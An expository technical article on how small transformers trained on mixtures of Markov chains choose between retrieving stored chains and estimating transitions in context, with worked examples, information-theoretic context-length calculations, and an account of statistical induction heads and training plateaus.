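# How context length and training decide the prediction strategy of transformers trained on mixtures of Markov chains

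## The task and four ways to predict the next state

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to its input sequence while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. For example, large language models can often carry on a task after a few worked examples in the prompt. Researchers also study in-context learning in much smaller networks on artificial data, because there they know which process generated each sequence and can calculate the best achievable accuracy. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) proposed one such setting in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They train a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current state.

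Because the same K chains produce every training sequence, two methods of prediction work on the training data. A network can store all K chains in its weights, infer which one produced a given sequence, and predict with the stored copy. It can also estimate the next state's probabilities from the sequence alone. The stored copies are of little use on a chain from outside the set, while estimation works as well as before. The experiments test which method describes a trained network's predictions, whether the network relies on counts of single states or of neighbouring pairs, and how the results depend on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the input.

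Both methods are possible only when K is between one chain and unlimited chains, so the extremes leave much less to study. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) compares transformers trained on one transition matrix with transformers that received a new matrix for every sequence. The first group quickly overfitted to the single matrix. Randomly permuting its C states, which in effect turns one matrix into C! matrices, brought the models close to the performance of those trained on unlimited new matrices.

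### Markov chains

A transition matrix holds everything there is to know about how a chain moves. It has one row for each current state, and the row lists the probabilities of the states that can come next, which sum to one. Here are two small chains on the states A and B, with names that describe their behaviour:

| Chain | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
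| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from the stationary distribution, the share of time a chain spends in each state over the long run. In a two-state chain, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A. For the sticky chain, this means the share of A times 0.1 equals the share of B times 0.4, so the chain spends 0.8 of its time in A and 0.2 in B.

A stationary distribution contains no information about the order of states. Shuffling a long sequence preserves the share of each state but destroys the pattern of transitions. Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single states, and bigram statistics are the frequencies of ordered pairs of neighbouring states. Both terms are borrowed from work on language models.

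### The network and how it learns

A transformer turns each state in its input into a vector, a list of numbers (64 in the standard version of these experiments), and then revises the vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a score between each position's vector and every vector up to and including that position, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next state.

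Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) point out in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a study of the same task, that only attention moves information between positions. A transformer therefore needs attention to count what has occurred in a sequence. Their network, like that of Park and colleagues, has two layers, the fewest with which anyone has shown all four strategies described below.

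The network is trained to predict the next state. At every position in a sequence, it outputs a probability for each possible next state. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next state, averaged over positions. For example, a network that gives each of ten states a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In each training step, the network makes these predictions and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

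### The training data

Park and colleagues used chains with C = 10 states. They drew every row of every transition matrix from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all lists of ten probabilities that sum to one are equally likely. The resulting rows are far from uniform. On average, the most likely next state has a probability of about 0.29, compared with 0.1 in a uniform row. K ranged from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two, and the K matrices stayed the same throughout training.

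To make a training sequence, Park and colleagues picked one of the K chains at random, drew a first state from its stationary distribution and ran the chain to a length of L = 512. Each input token is one of the ten states, and no label identifies the chain, so the network can identify it only from the states. Some chains came up more often than others because the selection probabilities were also drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, but Park and colleagues report that the exact values had no interesting effect. Gibson and colleagues picked all chains equally often and mostly used L = 256.

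Training ran for roughly 108,000 steps, each with a fresh batch of 128 sequences. The network almost never sees the same sequence twice, so it gains nothing by memorising sequences, but it can memorise the chains. The transition matrix of a ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, because each row of ten must sum to one, so 64 chains have 5,760 free numbers and 2,048 chains have 184,320. Estimating a chain from the context requires the same mechanism however many chains there are.

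Park and colleagues tested the network on two kinds of chain. Training chains (in-distribution) are the K chains in the training set. New chains (out-of-distribution) come from the same Dirichlet distribution and differ only in that their matrices never produced a training sequence. For each of the ten states, they generated a sequence ending in that state and recorded the network's ten probabilities for the next state. This gave a complete ten-by-ten matrix of predictions, which they compared with the true matrix.

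The comparison uses the KL divergence, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a predicted row q and a true row r it is

KL = Σⱼ q(j) × ln( q(j) / r(j) )

and it equals zero only when the two rows are identical. If the truth is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B and the prediction is an even split, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Park and colleagues averaged the ten rows, weighting each by the long-run share of its state, and then averaged over 30 repetitions. The measure is not symmetric. When Gibson and colleagues compare a network with an ideal predictor they put the ideal predictor's probabilities in the first position and the network's in the second, so figures from the two papers are not interchangeable.

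### Four strategies

Each of the four strategies uses either unigram or bigram statistics of the context, and predicts with either stored chains (retrieval) or the statistics themselves (inference). In the notation used here, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the states in the context, Tₖ(i→j) is the probability that stored chain k moves from state i to state j, and πₖ(i) is the long-run fraction of time that chain k spends in state i.

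Retrieval begins with a likelihood for each stored chain, the probability that the chain would have produced this context. Unigram retrieval multiplies long-run shares, as if the states were independent draws:

Uₖ = πₖ(x₁) × πₖ(x₂) × … × πₖ(xₙ)

Bigram retrieval multiplies transition probabilities, with the long-run share for the opening state:

Bₖ = πₖ(x₁) × Tₖ(x₁→x₂) × … × Tₖ(xₙ₋₁→xₙ)

From here on the two are the same. Each chain receives a weight wₖ in proportion to its likelihood times pₖ, the probability of picking that chain in training, and the weights sum to one. The prediction is the weighted average of the stored rows for the current state:

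P(next = j) = Σₖ wₖ × Tₖ(xₙ→j)

Unigram retrieval ignores the order of states when it identifies the chain, but uses the current state to predict the next one. It can therefore predict well once the state frequencies have identified the right chain.

Inference uses no stored chains. Unigram inference predicts each state in proportion to its frequency in the context, whatever the current state is:

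P(next = j) = (number of times j occurs) / n

Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state i:

P(next = j) = (1 + number of i→j transitions) / (C + number of transitions out of i)

Park and colleagues defined two more retrieval strategies, which identify a stored chain and then predict from its stationary distribution, ignoring the current state. These added little to the explanation of the network's behaviour, so the analysis uses only the other four.

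The names of these four strategies vary between papers. Gibson and colleagues call retrieval "memorisation" and inference "generalisation", and add the prefix 1 for unigram or 2 for bigram, which gives 1-Mem, 2-Mem, 1-Gen and 2-Gen.

### One sequence by hand

Suppose a network has stored the sticky and the alternating chain, each equally common in training, and the context is

A A B A A B A

It contains five As and two Bs. The six transitions are two A→A, two A→B and two B→A. The current state is A, and the task is to give the probability that B comes next.

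*Unigram retrieval.* The sticky chain has likelihood 0.8⁵ × 0.2², or 0.0131, and the alternating chain has 0.5⁷, or 0.0078. The sticky chain therefore gets weight 0.63 and the alternating chain 0.37, because the context has more As than Bs and the sticky chain produces A more often. From A, the sticky chain moves to B with probability 0.1 and the alternating chain with probability 0.8, so the predicted probability of B is 0.63 × 0.1 + 0.37 × 0.8 = 0.36.

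*Bigram retrieval.* The product is 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1² × 0.4², or 0.0010, for the sticky chain and 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.8² × 0.8², or 0.0082, for the alternating chain. The evidence now favors the alternating chain, with a weight of 0.89, because four switches in six moves are unlikely under the sticky chain. The predicted probability of B rises to 0.72.

*Unigram inference.* Two of the seven states are B, which gives 2/7, or 0.29.

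Two of A's four recorded successors are B, so with C = 2 the *bigram inference* formula gives (1 + 2) / (2 + 4) = 0.50.

The same seven states yield four predictions between 0.29 and 0.72. The best one depends on which chain generated the sequence. The table gives the KL divergence of each prediction for the current state, first if the sequence came from the alternating chain and then if it came from a new chain that moves from A to B half the time.

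| Strategy | Probability of B | KL, alternating chain | KL, new chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval (1-Mem) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Bigram retrieval (2-Mem) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Unigram inference (1-Gen) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Bigram inference (2-Gen) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

After seven states, bigram retrieval is nearly right if a stored chain produced the sequence, while bigram inference is still noticeably wrong. Bigram inference is the most accurate on a new chain, although its exact zero is a coincidence of the counts in this sequence. Unigram retrieval is also more accurate than bigram retrieval on the new chain, because it spreads its weight over two wrong chains whose average happens to be closer to the truth than the one chain bigram retrieval selects.

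Retrieval can also only predict weighted averages of these two chains, so it can't put the probability of B after A below 0.1 or above 0.8, a limit that inference doesn't have. If the pattern A A B kept repeating, bigram retrieval would settle at the alternating chain's probability of 0.8, while bigram inference would stay at about 0.5, because B follows about half of the A's in the context.

### Two priors

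Retrieval and inference are both Bayesian, as Park and colleagues stress, even though inference can look like plain counting. Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible chains before any context is seen. The context then shifts probability towards the chains that fit it, which gives the posterior, and the prediction is the average over all chains under the posterior. Gibson and colleagues derive all four strategies this way. The retrieval pair uses a prior that places all its probability on the K stored chains, while the inference pair uses a Dirichlet prior over every possible chain.

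The 1 and C in the formula for bigram inference come from that second prior. With two states, a flat prior treats the unknown probability p of moving from A to B as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After two A→B and two A→A transitions, the posterior is proportional to p² × (1 − p)², and its mean is 3/6. In general, the flat prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation, or pseudo-count, of every transition. This matters most when there are few real observations. In the worked sequence, B has been followed by A twice and never by B, so raw counts would give B→B a probability of 0, while the formula gives it 1/4. The imaginary observations have less effect as the context grows.

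Park and colleagues use no pseudo-counts in unigram inference, while Gibson and colleagues add a pseudo-count of one for each state, which would change the 2/7 above to 3/9. They present this as an approximation, because the exact distribution of long-run shares across randomly drawn matrices is unknown. The choice makes little difference once the context contains hundreds of states.

The two unigram strategies apply Bayes' rule but wrongly assume that states arrive independently of one another, so being Bayesian does not make them good. When a predictor can use full information about order, the best possible strategy is bigram retrieval on training chains and bigram inference on new chains. Gibson and colleagues also show that statistics of three or more states in a row add nothing. Given a long context, a predictor that may use the last two states ends up with the same probabilities as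 one that uses only the last, because each state in the chain depends only on the one before it. These rankings are for ideal predictors with unlimited storage, so they may not hold for a two-layer network with 64-number vectors.

The difference between the priors also shrinks as K grows. The stored chains are drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, so a larger collection covers the space of chains more densely. The predictions of bigram retrieval are easy to tell apart from those of bigram inference at small K, but for a context of fixed length they approach them as K grows.

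The same division appears outside Markov chains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a memorising predictor, with a prior over the tasks in the training set, and a generalising predictor, with a prior over the distribution those tasks came from. It finds that transformers move between the two in linear regression, classification, and a simpler sequence task of drawing balls from urns. Papers on classification often use "in-context learning" only for the generalising kind and call the other "in-weights learning". For Markov chains, it is more natural to use "in-context learning" for both, since retrieval also requires reading the context to identify a chain.

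### Three axes and two lengths

In physics, a phase diagram shows the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Park and colleagues applied the idea to their networks, using a diagram with three axes: the number of training steps, the number of chains K, and the context length n, which is the number of states in the input when the network makes the prediction being tested. An algorithmic phase is a continuous region of this diagram in which one strategy describes the network's predictions. The phases describe only the network's behaviour, not how it produces that behaviour internally.

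To change K, the researchers train a new network from scratch on a different set of chains. To change the number of training steps, they load an earlier or later saved copy from the same run. To change n, they give the same saved copy a shorter or longer sequence, with the same weights. If the strategy shifts with n, the same network's predictions resemble one strategy on short sequences and another on long ones.

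The context length n differs from L, the length of the training sequences. Park and colleagues trained at L = 512 and tested at n = 400 unless they state otherwise. Because the loss covers every position, each training sequence of 512 states trains the network to predict from contexts of every length from 1 to 511, so a test at n = 50 uses a context length covered in training.

During training, L determines how much of the loss comes from long contexts. About 80 per cent of the predictions in a sequence are based on more than 100 states at L = 512, compared with about 21 per cent at L = 128. Retrieval needs fewer states than inference to predict well, so a small L favours retrieval in the training loss, and this advantage shrinks as L grows. Changing L can therefore alter what the network learns, whereas changing n alters only the input to a trained network.

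## How much context each way of predicting needs

This section gives the best performance each of the four strategies could achieve at a given context length, before the results for trained networks. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from the strategies' definitions. They assume ideal predictors and chains with C = 10 states and flat Dirichlet rows.

### Recognising a chain from its transitions

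In bigram retrieval, each observed transition lowers a wrong chain's log-likelihood relative to the right chain's by, on average, the KL divergence between their rows. For two random rows drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, this divergence averages 1 − 1/C, or 0.9 nats. This is the difference between two averages. The average of −ln r(j) over a random row r is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or 2.829. The average entropy of a row, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the row, is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 1.929.

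After ln K / 0.9 transitions, the likelihood of the observed sequence is K times lower under a typical wrong chain than under the correct one. This takes about 5 transitions for K = 64 and between 8 and 9 for K = 2,048.

These numbers are too optimistic because they are based on the typical wrong chain, and among 63 or 2,047 wrong chains, a few will fit a short sequence well by luck. Information theory limits how quickly the right chain can be identified. Without any knowledge of the chain, the loss on the next state can be kept to at most ln 10, or 2.303 nats, and with full knowledge it averages 1.929 nats. One transition can therefore reveal at most 0.37 nats about which chain generated the sequence. Picking one chain out of 64 takes ln 64 = 4.16 nats, so it needs at least 11 transitions, and picking one out of 2,048 needs at least 20. After only 5 transitions with K = 64, the remaining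 uncertainty is still equal to a choice among about ten chains.

The overlap between two rows q and r, Σⱼ √(q(j) × r(j)), gives an approximate upper limit on the context needed. It averages 0.81. The probability that a particular wrong chain outscores the right one is at most roughly the product of the overlaps along the sequence. Summing this probability over all wrong chains suggests that about 45 transitions for K = 64 and 65 for K = 2,048 are enough to pick the right chain 99 per cent of the time.

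### Recognising a chain from its state frequencies

Unigram retrieval needs much more context, because the long-run shares of states are similar across chains. A state's share is a weighted average of the ten probabilities of moving into it. Each probability has a standard deviation of 0.09, so an average of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and most shares lie between 0.07 and 0.13. The KL divergence between two chains' stationary distributions is about 0.09 nats, a tenth of the figure for transitions. Dividing ln K by this divergence gives an estimated context of 46 states for K = 64 and 85 for K = 2,048.

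Luck distorts this estimate even more. The frequency of a state in a context of n states has a sampling error of about 0.3/√n, which is 0.03 at n = 100. At that length the error in a measured frequency is as large as the differences between chains. Ten shares that sum to one amount to nine independent measurements, and the standard formula for noisy measurements then gives a total of about

(9/2) × ln(1 + n/100)

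nats of information about the chain. This reaches ln 64 at n = 150 and ln 2,048 only at n = 440.

| Strategy | K | ln K / average separation | Minimum | Enough for 99 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram retrieval | 64 | 5 | 11 | 45 |
| Bigram retrieval | 2,048 | 8–9 | 20 | 65 |
| Unigram retrieval | 64 | 46 | 150 | 1,200 |
| Unigram retrieval | 2,048 | 85 | 440 | 2,900 |

The last column comes from an upper bound on the error rate, so the true requirement lies between the last two columns. Even so, the methods differ greatly at the standard test length of n = 400. Bigram retrieval identifies a single chain well before that point for every K in these experiments. Unigram retrieval will usually have found the right chain among 64 by then, but it can't reliably identify one among 2,048.

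### Estimating a chain from counts

Bigram inference learns each row only from visits to that row's state, and with ten states each gets about n/10 visits. These visits clump together very little, because the dependence between successive states fades almost at once in these chains. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the probabilities of being in the same state two steps later, summed over the ten states, exceed the value for independent draws by only about 0.08. The average return probability is therefore 0.108 instead of 0.1, and the excess shrinks quickly with more steps.

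Estimating C − 1 free probabilities from many observations adds about (C − 1)/(2 × visits) nats to the expected loss. At n = 400 there are about 40 visits per state, so the added loss is about 9/80, or 0.11 nats. Unequal visits hardly change this average, because a rare state's row is poorly estimated but is seldom needed for a prediction, and the two effects cancel. *On Learning Markov Chains* makes a similar point about rare states in its 2018 analysis of prediction error.

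The pseudo-counts in the formula reduce the error further. Averaging over the posterior gives an error close to 5/(visits + 10), or 0.10 nats at n = 400, measured as KL(model, truth), the direction Park and colleagues use.

The general theory gives a similar rate. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) proves that the best achievable error for a chain with C states is of order (C²/n) × ln(n/C²), and that an average of add-one estimators reaches it. The calculation here gives C²/n without the logarithm. The theorem covers the worst possible chain, while these experiments draw chains at random, which rarely produces the structure that makes prediction hardest.

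More context can't remove all the error in unigram inference, because even exact long-run shares don't give the transition probabilities in the current row. That row supplies about a tenth of the stationary distribution, so the cross-entropy is 0.9 × 2.829 + 0.1 × 1.929 = 2.74 nats. Subtracting the stationary distribution's entropy of 2.26 nats leaves an error of 0.48 nats. Sampling error adds about 4.5/n nats.

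| Context length n | Visits per state | Bigram inference | Unigram inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

A uniform guess, which gives every state a probability of 0.1, has an error of 2.829 − ln 10, or 0.53 nats. Unigram inference needs about 100 states of context to match that.

Whether bigram inference starts out behind unigram inference depends on the pseudo-counts. Bigram inference splits the same context among ten rows, so with raw transition counts its error would be about 45/n, which falls below unigram inference's 0.48 + 4.5/n at roughly 80 states. With the add-one formula there is no such crossover, because bigram inference starts at the uniform guess and improves from there, while the unsmoothed unigram formula starts by giving the only state in the context a probability of 1, for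 an average loss of 2.83 nats.

The result also does not depend on Park and colleagues' choice of direction. With the truth in the first position, bigram inference is the best possible strategy on new chains at every length, except that it ignores the slight evidence in the opening state. Any advantage of counting single states over counting transitions must therefore come from something other than accuracy, such as being easier for a network to learn.

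### Retrieval on chains from the training set

On a training chain, bigram retrieval has almost no error once it has identified the chain, so its advantage over bigram inference is inference's remaining error. That error is 0.34 nats at n = 50, 0.25 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 400. The advantage is largest at moderate context lengths and shrinks roughly as 1/n after that.

Retrieval also has only a small advantage over bigram inference at the very start of the context. With 2,048 stored chains and a handful of observed transitions, hundreds of chains still fit the context, and the weighted average of their rows is close to the bigram prediction. The advantage grows only as fewer candidate chains remain.

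### Retrieval on new chains

Retrieval can do worse than a uniform guess on a new chain. The uniform guess has a loss of 0.53 nats, while predicting with another chain picked at random has a loss of 0.9. The loss is 0.37 nats higher because the wrong chain's rows have peaks unrelated to the true chain, while a uniform row has no peaks.

More context helps retrieval find the stored chain most like the new one. With two states, that chain is usually a better guide than an average over all the stored chains, because a two-state chain has only two free numbers and even a modest collection will contain a close match. This is less likely to hold with ten states, where a chain has 90 free numbers. A stored chain may resemble the new one in three or four rows, but hardly any collection will contain one that resembles it in all ten.

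Park and colleagues tested this argument in an appendix. They drew a new chain and measured its KL divergence from the nearest member of a set of random chains and from the set's average chain. They repeated this with 30 seeds for different numbers of states. The divergence from the nearest chain grew quickly with the number of states, while the divergence from the average stayed roughly constant, so with many states the new chain was closer to the average than to any chain in the set. The size of the set had only a mild effect.

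The formulas for C states show why the average still predicts so well. A uniform guess has a distance of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(C − 1) − ln C, which is 0.31 nats for two states, 0.53 for ten and never more than 0.58. As C grows, a random chain's distance rises from 0.5 towards 1, and the nearest chain's distance rises towards that of a random chain because close matches become rarer.

At C = 10 the margin is not large. Judging by the mean and spread of the distances, the nearest of 64 chains should be a little under 0.6 nats from a new chain, and the nearest of 2,048 a little under 0.5, which is slightly better than the uniform guess. But bigram retrieval doesn't necessarily find that chain, because it favours the one under which the context is most probable. That is the chain with the smallest KL divergence when the truth is in the first position, whereas Park and colleagues measure error in the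 opposite direction. Allowing for this, the error of the chain it picks should be very roughly 0.7 nats for K = 64 and 0.6 for K = 2,048.

An ideal bigram retriever should get worse on new chains as the context grows. With little context, it averages over many stored chains and does about as well as a uniform guess. With more context, it puts most of its weight on one wrong chain. Trained networks may not get worse in the same way, since they may change strategy with context length.

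### Lengths at which strategies look alike

Comparing a network with the ideal predictors can identify its strategy only at context lengths where those predictors disagree, and these lengths differ from one pair of strategies to another.

On training chains, the two retrieval strategies' predictions become alike when K is small and the context is long. As Gibson and colleagues note, both strategies then predict with the true chain's transition matrix, so the predictions no longer reveal which statistics identified the chain. At K = 64, the strategies are much easier to tell apart with a context of 30 states than with one of 400, because after 30 states bigram retrieval has usually identified the chain, while unigram retrieval has made little progress.

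At large K, the two unigram strategies become hard to tell apart. Gibson and colleagues found that their networks resembled both in this region, which they attributed to both predictors being fairly close to uniform. The calculation above explains why unigram retrieval would be close to uniform. It needs at least 440 states to single out one of 2,048 chains, but their sequences had only 256, so it averaged over many chains throughout each sequence.

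With 2,048 chains, bigram retrieval and bigram inference make similar predictions for roughly the first 20 transitions, so they are hard to tell apart in short contexts. At n = 400, forty visits to each state yield about 66 nats of information about the chain. Retrieval and inference would agree at that length only if the stored collection held around e⁶⁶, or 10²⁸, chains, far more than in any experiment. A network trained on 2,048 chains that matches bigram inference at n = 400 is therefore not also matching bigram retrieval.

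When two predictors nearly agree, small measurement errors can also distort the statistics that researchers use to compare a network with them. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate a relative distance. They subtract the network's distance from one predictor from its distance from the other, divide by the distance between the two predictors, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. If the predictors are 0.5 nats apart, an error of 0.005 nats in the difference shifts the score by 0.005. If they are 0.01 nats apart, the same error shifts it by 0.25, enough to make an even split look like a clear preference. Fitted strategy weights have the same weakness, because moving weight between two nearly identical predictions hardly changes the fit.

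## Unlimited chains: from counting states to counting transitions

When every training sequence comes from a newly drawn chain, there is no fixed set of chains to memorise, so only the two inference strategies are useful. Bigram inference ends up far more accurate than unigram inference, but networks learn unigram inference first, use it for a long time, and then switch quickly to bigram inference.

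In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data of this kind. Most of their chains had C = 2 or C = 3 states, with flat Dirichlet rows as in the ten-state experiments, and each sequence was L = 100 states long. The networks had two attention layers, no MLPs and vectors of 16 numbers.

### Three stages of training

At first, the networks' predictions were close to uniform. The test loss then fell quickly to the level of unigram inference, improved only slightly over a long plateau, and fell quickly again to near the best possible loss.

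A network can match a strategy's loss without using that strategy, so Edelman and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the networks' predictions and those of each strategy. On the plateau, the predictions were much closer to unigram inference than to bigram inference. During the second fall in loss, they moved towards bigram inference and away from unigram inference. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although at different times.

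The unigram stage improves predictions much more when chains have few states. On long sequences from two-state chains, a uniform guess loses about 0.21 nats more than a predictor that knows the chain, and counting states removes about three-fifths of that excess. With ten states, the excess is 0.37 nats, and counting states removes only about a ninth of it. (These figures are new calculations from the definitions.) When Edelman and colleagues used more than three states, they needed sequences of 200 states to see the unigram stage, because counting states and counting transitions were too close in accuracy at 100. The loss plateaued before its final drop at both lengths.

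### The circuit that counts transitions

Earlier research on language models found induction heads, circuits that locate a previous occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The networks here form a statistical induction head, which averages over all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

For example, suppose the sequence is A A B A A B A. In the first attention layer, each position attends to the one before it, so its vector holds both its own state and the previous state. The current state is A, so the second layer attends to the positions whose previous state was also A. These are positions 2, 3, 5 and 6, which hold A, B, A and B. Their average gives A and B a weight of one half each, which is the raw frequency of each state after A.

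Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in the attention weights. Attention was uniform at first. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

Single-layer transformers learned only unigram inference, even with eight times as much training, and adding MLPs or changing the position encoding didn't help. A single attention layer can find earlier copies of the current state, but the vectors at those positions don't contain which state came next.

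### Does the unigram stage delay the bigram stage?

To find out whether the unigram solution helps or hinders learning bigram inference, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on several distributions of two-state chains and tested them all on the original one. At one extreme, A and B had nearly identical rows, so the next state hardly depended on the current one and unigram inference was close to optimal. At the other, A and B had nearly the same probability of repeating, so every chain spent about half its time in each state and counting states was no better than guessing. Networks trained on this second kind of chain learned bigram inference much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

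A simpler model may explain why. It has a weight for each distance the first layer can look back, and a matrix that scores how well the state at that distance matches the current state. Edelman and colleagues started all of these weights at constant values and calculated the first two steps of gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

After one training step on two-state chains, the matching matrix's entries for equal states have grown about four times as much as its entries for unequal states. The first layer has not yet learned anything useful. Its largest increase is at distance zero, where each position attends to its own state, and the increases shrink with distance. The weight on the previous state becomes the largest only in the second step, when the matrix has begun to favour equal states.

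This order of learning takes the model past the unigram solution, because a nearly uniform matching matrix and a first layer that attends mostly to distance zero together amount to counting states. For chains with equal repeat probabilities, the strong pull towards distance zero disappears from the calculation, which is consistent with the faster training.

However, the simple model does not fully explain the plateau. When Edelman and colleagues trained it, it stayed at the unigram solution only briefly or not at all. Their proof that it can reach bigram inference in two steps also requires switching to specially chosen chains for the second step and replaces the usual loss with a margin loss, which penalises a correct answer only if its lead over the others is too small.

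One prediction that carried over to transformers is that, on the way to the right solution, the first layer should give extra weight to all odd distances (1, 3, 5 and so on), although only distance 1 is useful. In a two-state chain, the correlation between states d steps apart is λᵈ, where λ is the sum of the two repeat probabilities minus one. λ is 0.5 for the sticky chain and −0.6 for the alternating chain. For chains with equal repeat probabilities, the training signal at distance d is proportional to the average of λᵈ⁺¹. This average is positive when d is odd, but when d is even, the contributions from positive and negative λ cancel. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

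### Longer patterns

An n-gram source generates each state from the n − 1 states before it, so a Markov chain is a 2-gram source. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of 200 states from 3-gram sources, with three attention heads per layer. (Heads are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.) Training had four stages, in which predictions were first uniform, then based on counts of single states, then pairs and finally triples. The loss again had long plateaus and sudden drops. Networks with one head per layer did not get past the stage of counting pairs.

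*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows the same stepwise pattern for a 4-gram source. The test loss levels off at the losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram estimators before reaching that of the 4-gram estimator.

### Why training stalls

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus through the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For a weight θ, a predicted distribution q and the true next-state distribution r, it is the average over sequences of

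Σⱼ ( q(j) − r(j) ) × ∂ ln q(j) / ∂θ

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is how sensitive the prediction is to the weight. A small change in the weight lowers the average loss only if the two are correlated.

A network that does unigram inference on very long sequences from a chain with transition matrix T and long-run state shares π predicts the next state j with probability π(j), while the true probability after state i is T(i→j). The error is large for most current states, but it averages to zero over them, because the average of T(i→j), weighted by how often the chain is in i, is π(j). If the prediction's sensitivity to each weight is the same for all current states, the gradient is zero, so no small change to a single weight would improve the network's poor predictions.

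Varre and colleagues prove a general version, in which the gradient vanishes when the sensitivities depend only on the chain and the last few states, and the network predicts correctly given those states. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they construct weights that count patterns of each length up to n. The gradient at the solutions that count shorter patterns goes to zero as the sequences and the attention weights grow without limit, so they call these solutions near-stationary points. Their result covers any pattern length and number of states, whereas the calculation by Edelman and colleagues covers the first steps on two-state chains.

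The proof explains why progress is slow once a network has reached such a solution, but not how the network leaves it or how long that takes. Both depend on the small gradient that remains at finite length.

### Two parameters and two weak biases

Gibson and colleagues calculated this remaining gradient with a much smaller transformer, which they trained to predict only the state after the last position. All ten states are statistically interchangeable, so any learned table that compares states needs only one value for "same" and one for "different". Attention depends only on the difference between these values, so each table reduces to a single number. This leaves eight parameters, plus a learned weight for each distance back that a layer can attend. The final prediction is a weighted mixture of four others: a repeat of the current state, the first layer's average of states, the second layer's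 average of states, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages.

The small network stays at unigram inference for a long time and then drops sharply to bigram inference, as the full one does. Two numbers account for nearly all of the change:

- δ, the extra attention score that the first layer gives to the previous state;
- β, the strength with which the second layer attends to positions whose stored state matches the current one.

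When both are zero, attention is uniform and the network counts states. When both are large, it has a statistical induction head.

Neither parameter helps much without the other. Matching on the current state helps little if the first layer has stored only an average of everything so far, and storing the previous state has little effect if the second layer doesn't use it. To a first approximation, the loss near the unigram solution therefore depends on the product β × δ. It falls if both parameters rise, but also if both become negative, so this approximation can't explain why networks always end up with the induction head.

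A more careful calculation shows two weak upward biases. The bias in δ comes from the small excess of two-step returns described earlier. Because of this excess, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the second-to-last state in the context, so attending to that state improves the first layer's average.

The bias in β comes from early positions. Suppose B often follows A. At each B, the first layer averages over all the states so far, including the A that probably came just before, so A is slightly over-represented in the average. Matching on A therefore favours positions that hold B, the likely next state. The effect at position i is about 1/i, because the preceding state is one of i states in the average. Summed over a sequence, this gives H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, or roughly ln L.

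Near the unigram solution, the two growth rates are

dβ/dt ≈ I × H / (3L)  and  dδ/dt ≈ F / (3L)

where t is training time and F is the excess of two-step returns, 0.08 for ten-state chains. The number I measures how far a chain's rows differ from its long-run shares, and it is positive for any chain in which the current state matters. If all long-run shares are treated as equal, I is also about 0.08, so β grows roughly H times as fast as δ, or 7.5 times at L = 1,024. Edelman and colleagues' simple model likewise learned the second layer first.

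The jump is sudden because, once β is above zero, the product term makes δ grow faster, and a larger δ makes β grow faster. Attention weights also rise exponentially with the scores. At position i, the first layer gives the previous state a share of e^δ / (e^δ + i − 1). At position 200, this share is about 1 per cent for δ = 1, 21 per cent for δ = 4 and 67 per cent for δ = 6.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence after generating it. This removes the link between that state and the next one, and therefore the direct bias in δ, but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. Under the theory, β should still grow in proportion to t. δ can now grow only through its coupling to β, so its growth rate should be proportional to t and its value to t². In the simulations, δ grew linearly on the original data and quadratically on the resampled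 data, while β grew linearly on both.

The formulas also complicate the finding that networks learn faster when counting states is useless. In two-state chains, F equals the average of λ², which doubles from 1/6 for the original chains to 1/3 for chains with equal repeat probabilities, and the quantity I at least doubles. Removing the unigram signal this way therefore also makes the pull towards the induction head at least twice as strong, so the experiment can't show how much of the speed-up comes from each change. In Gibson and colleagues' model, the unigram solution even helps a little, because the direct bias in δ acts through the first layer's average, a part of the mixture that the final solution doesn't use.

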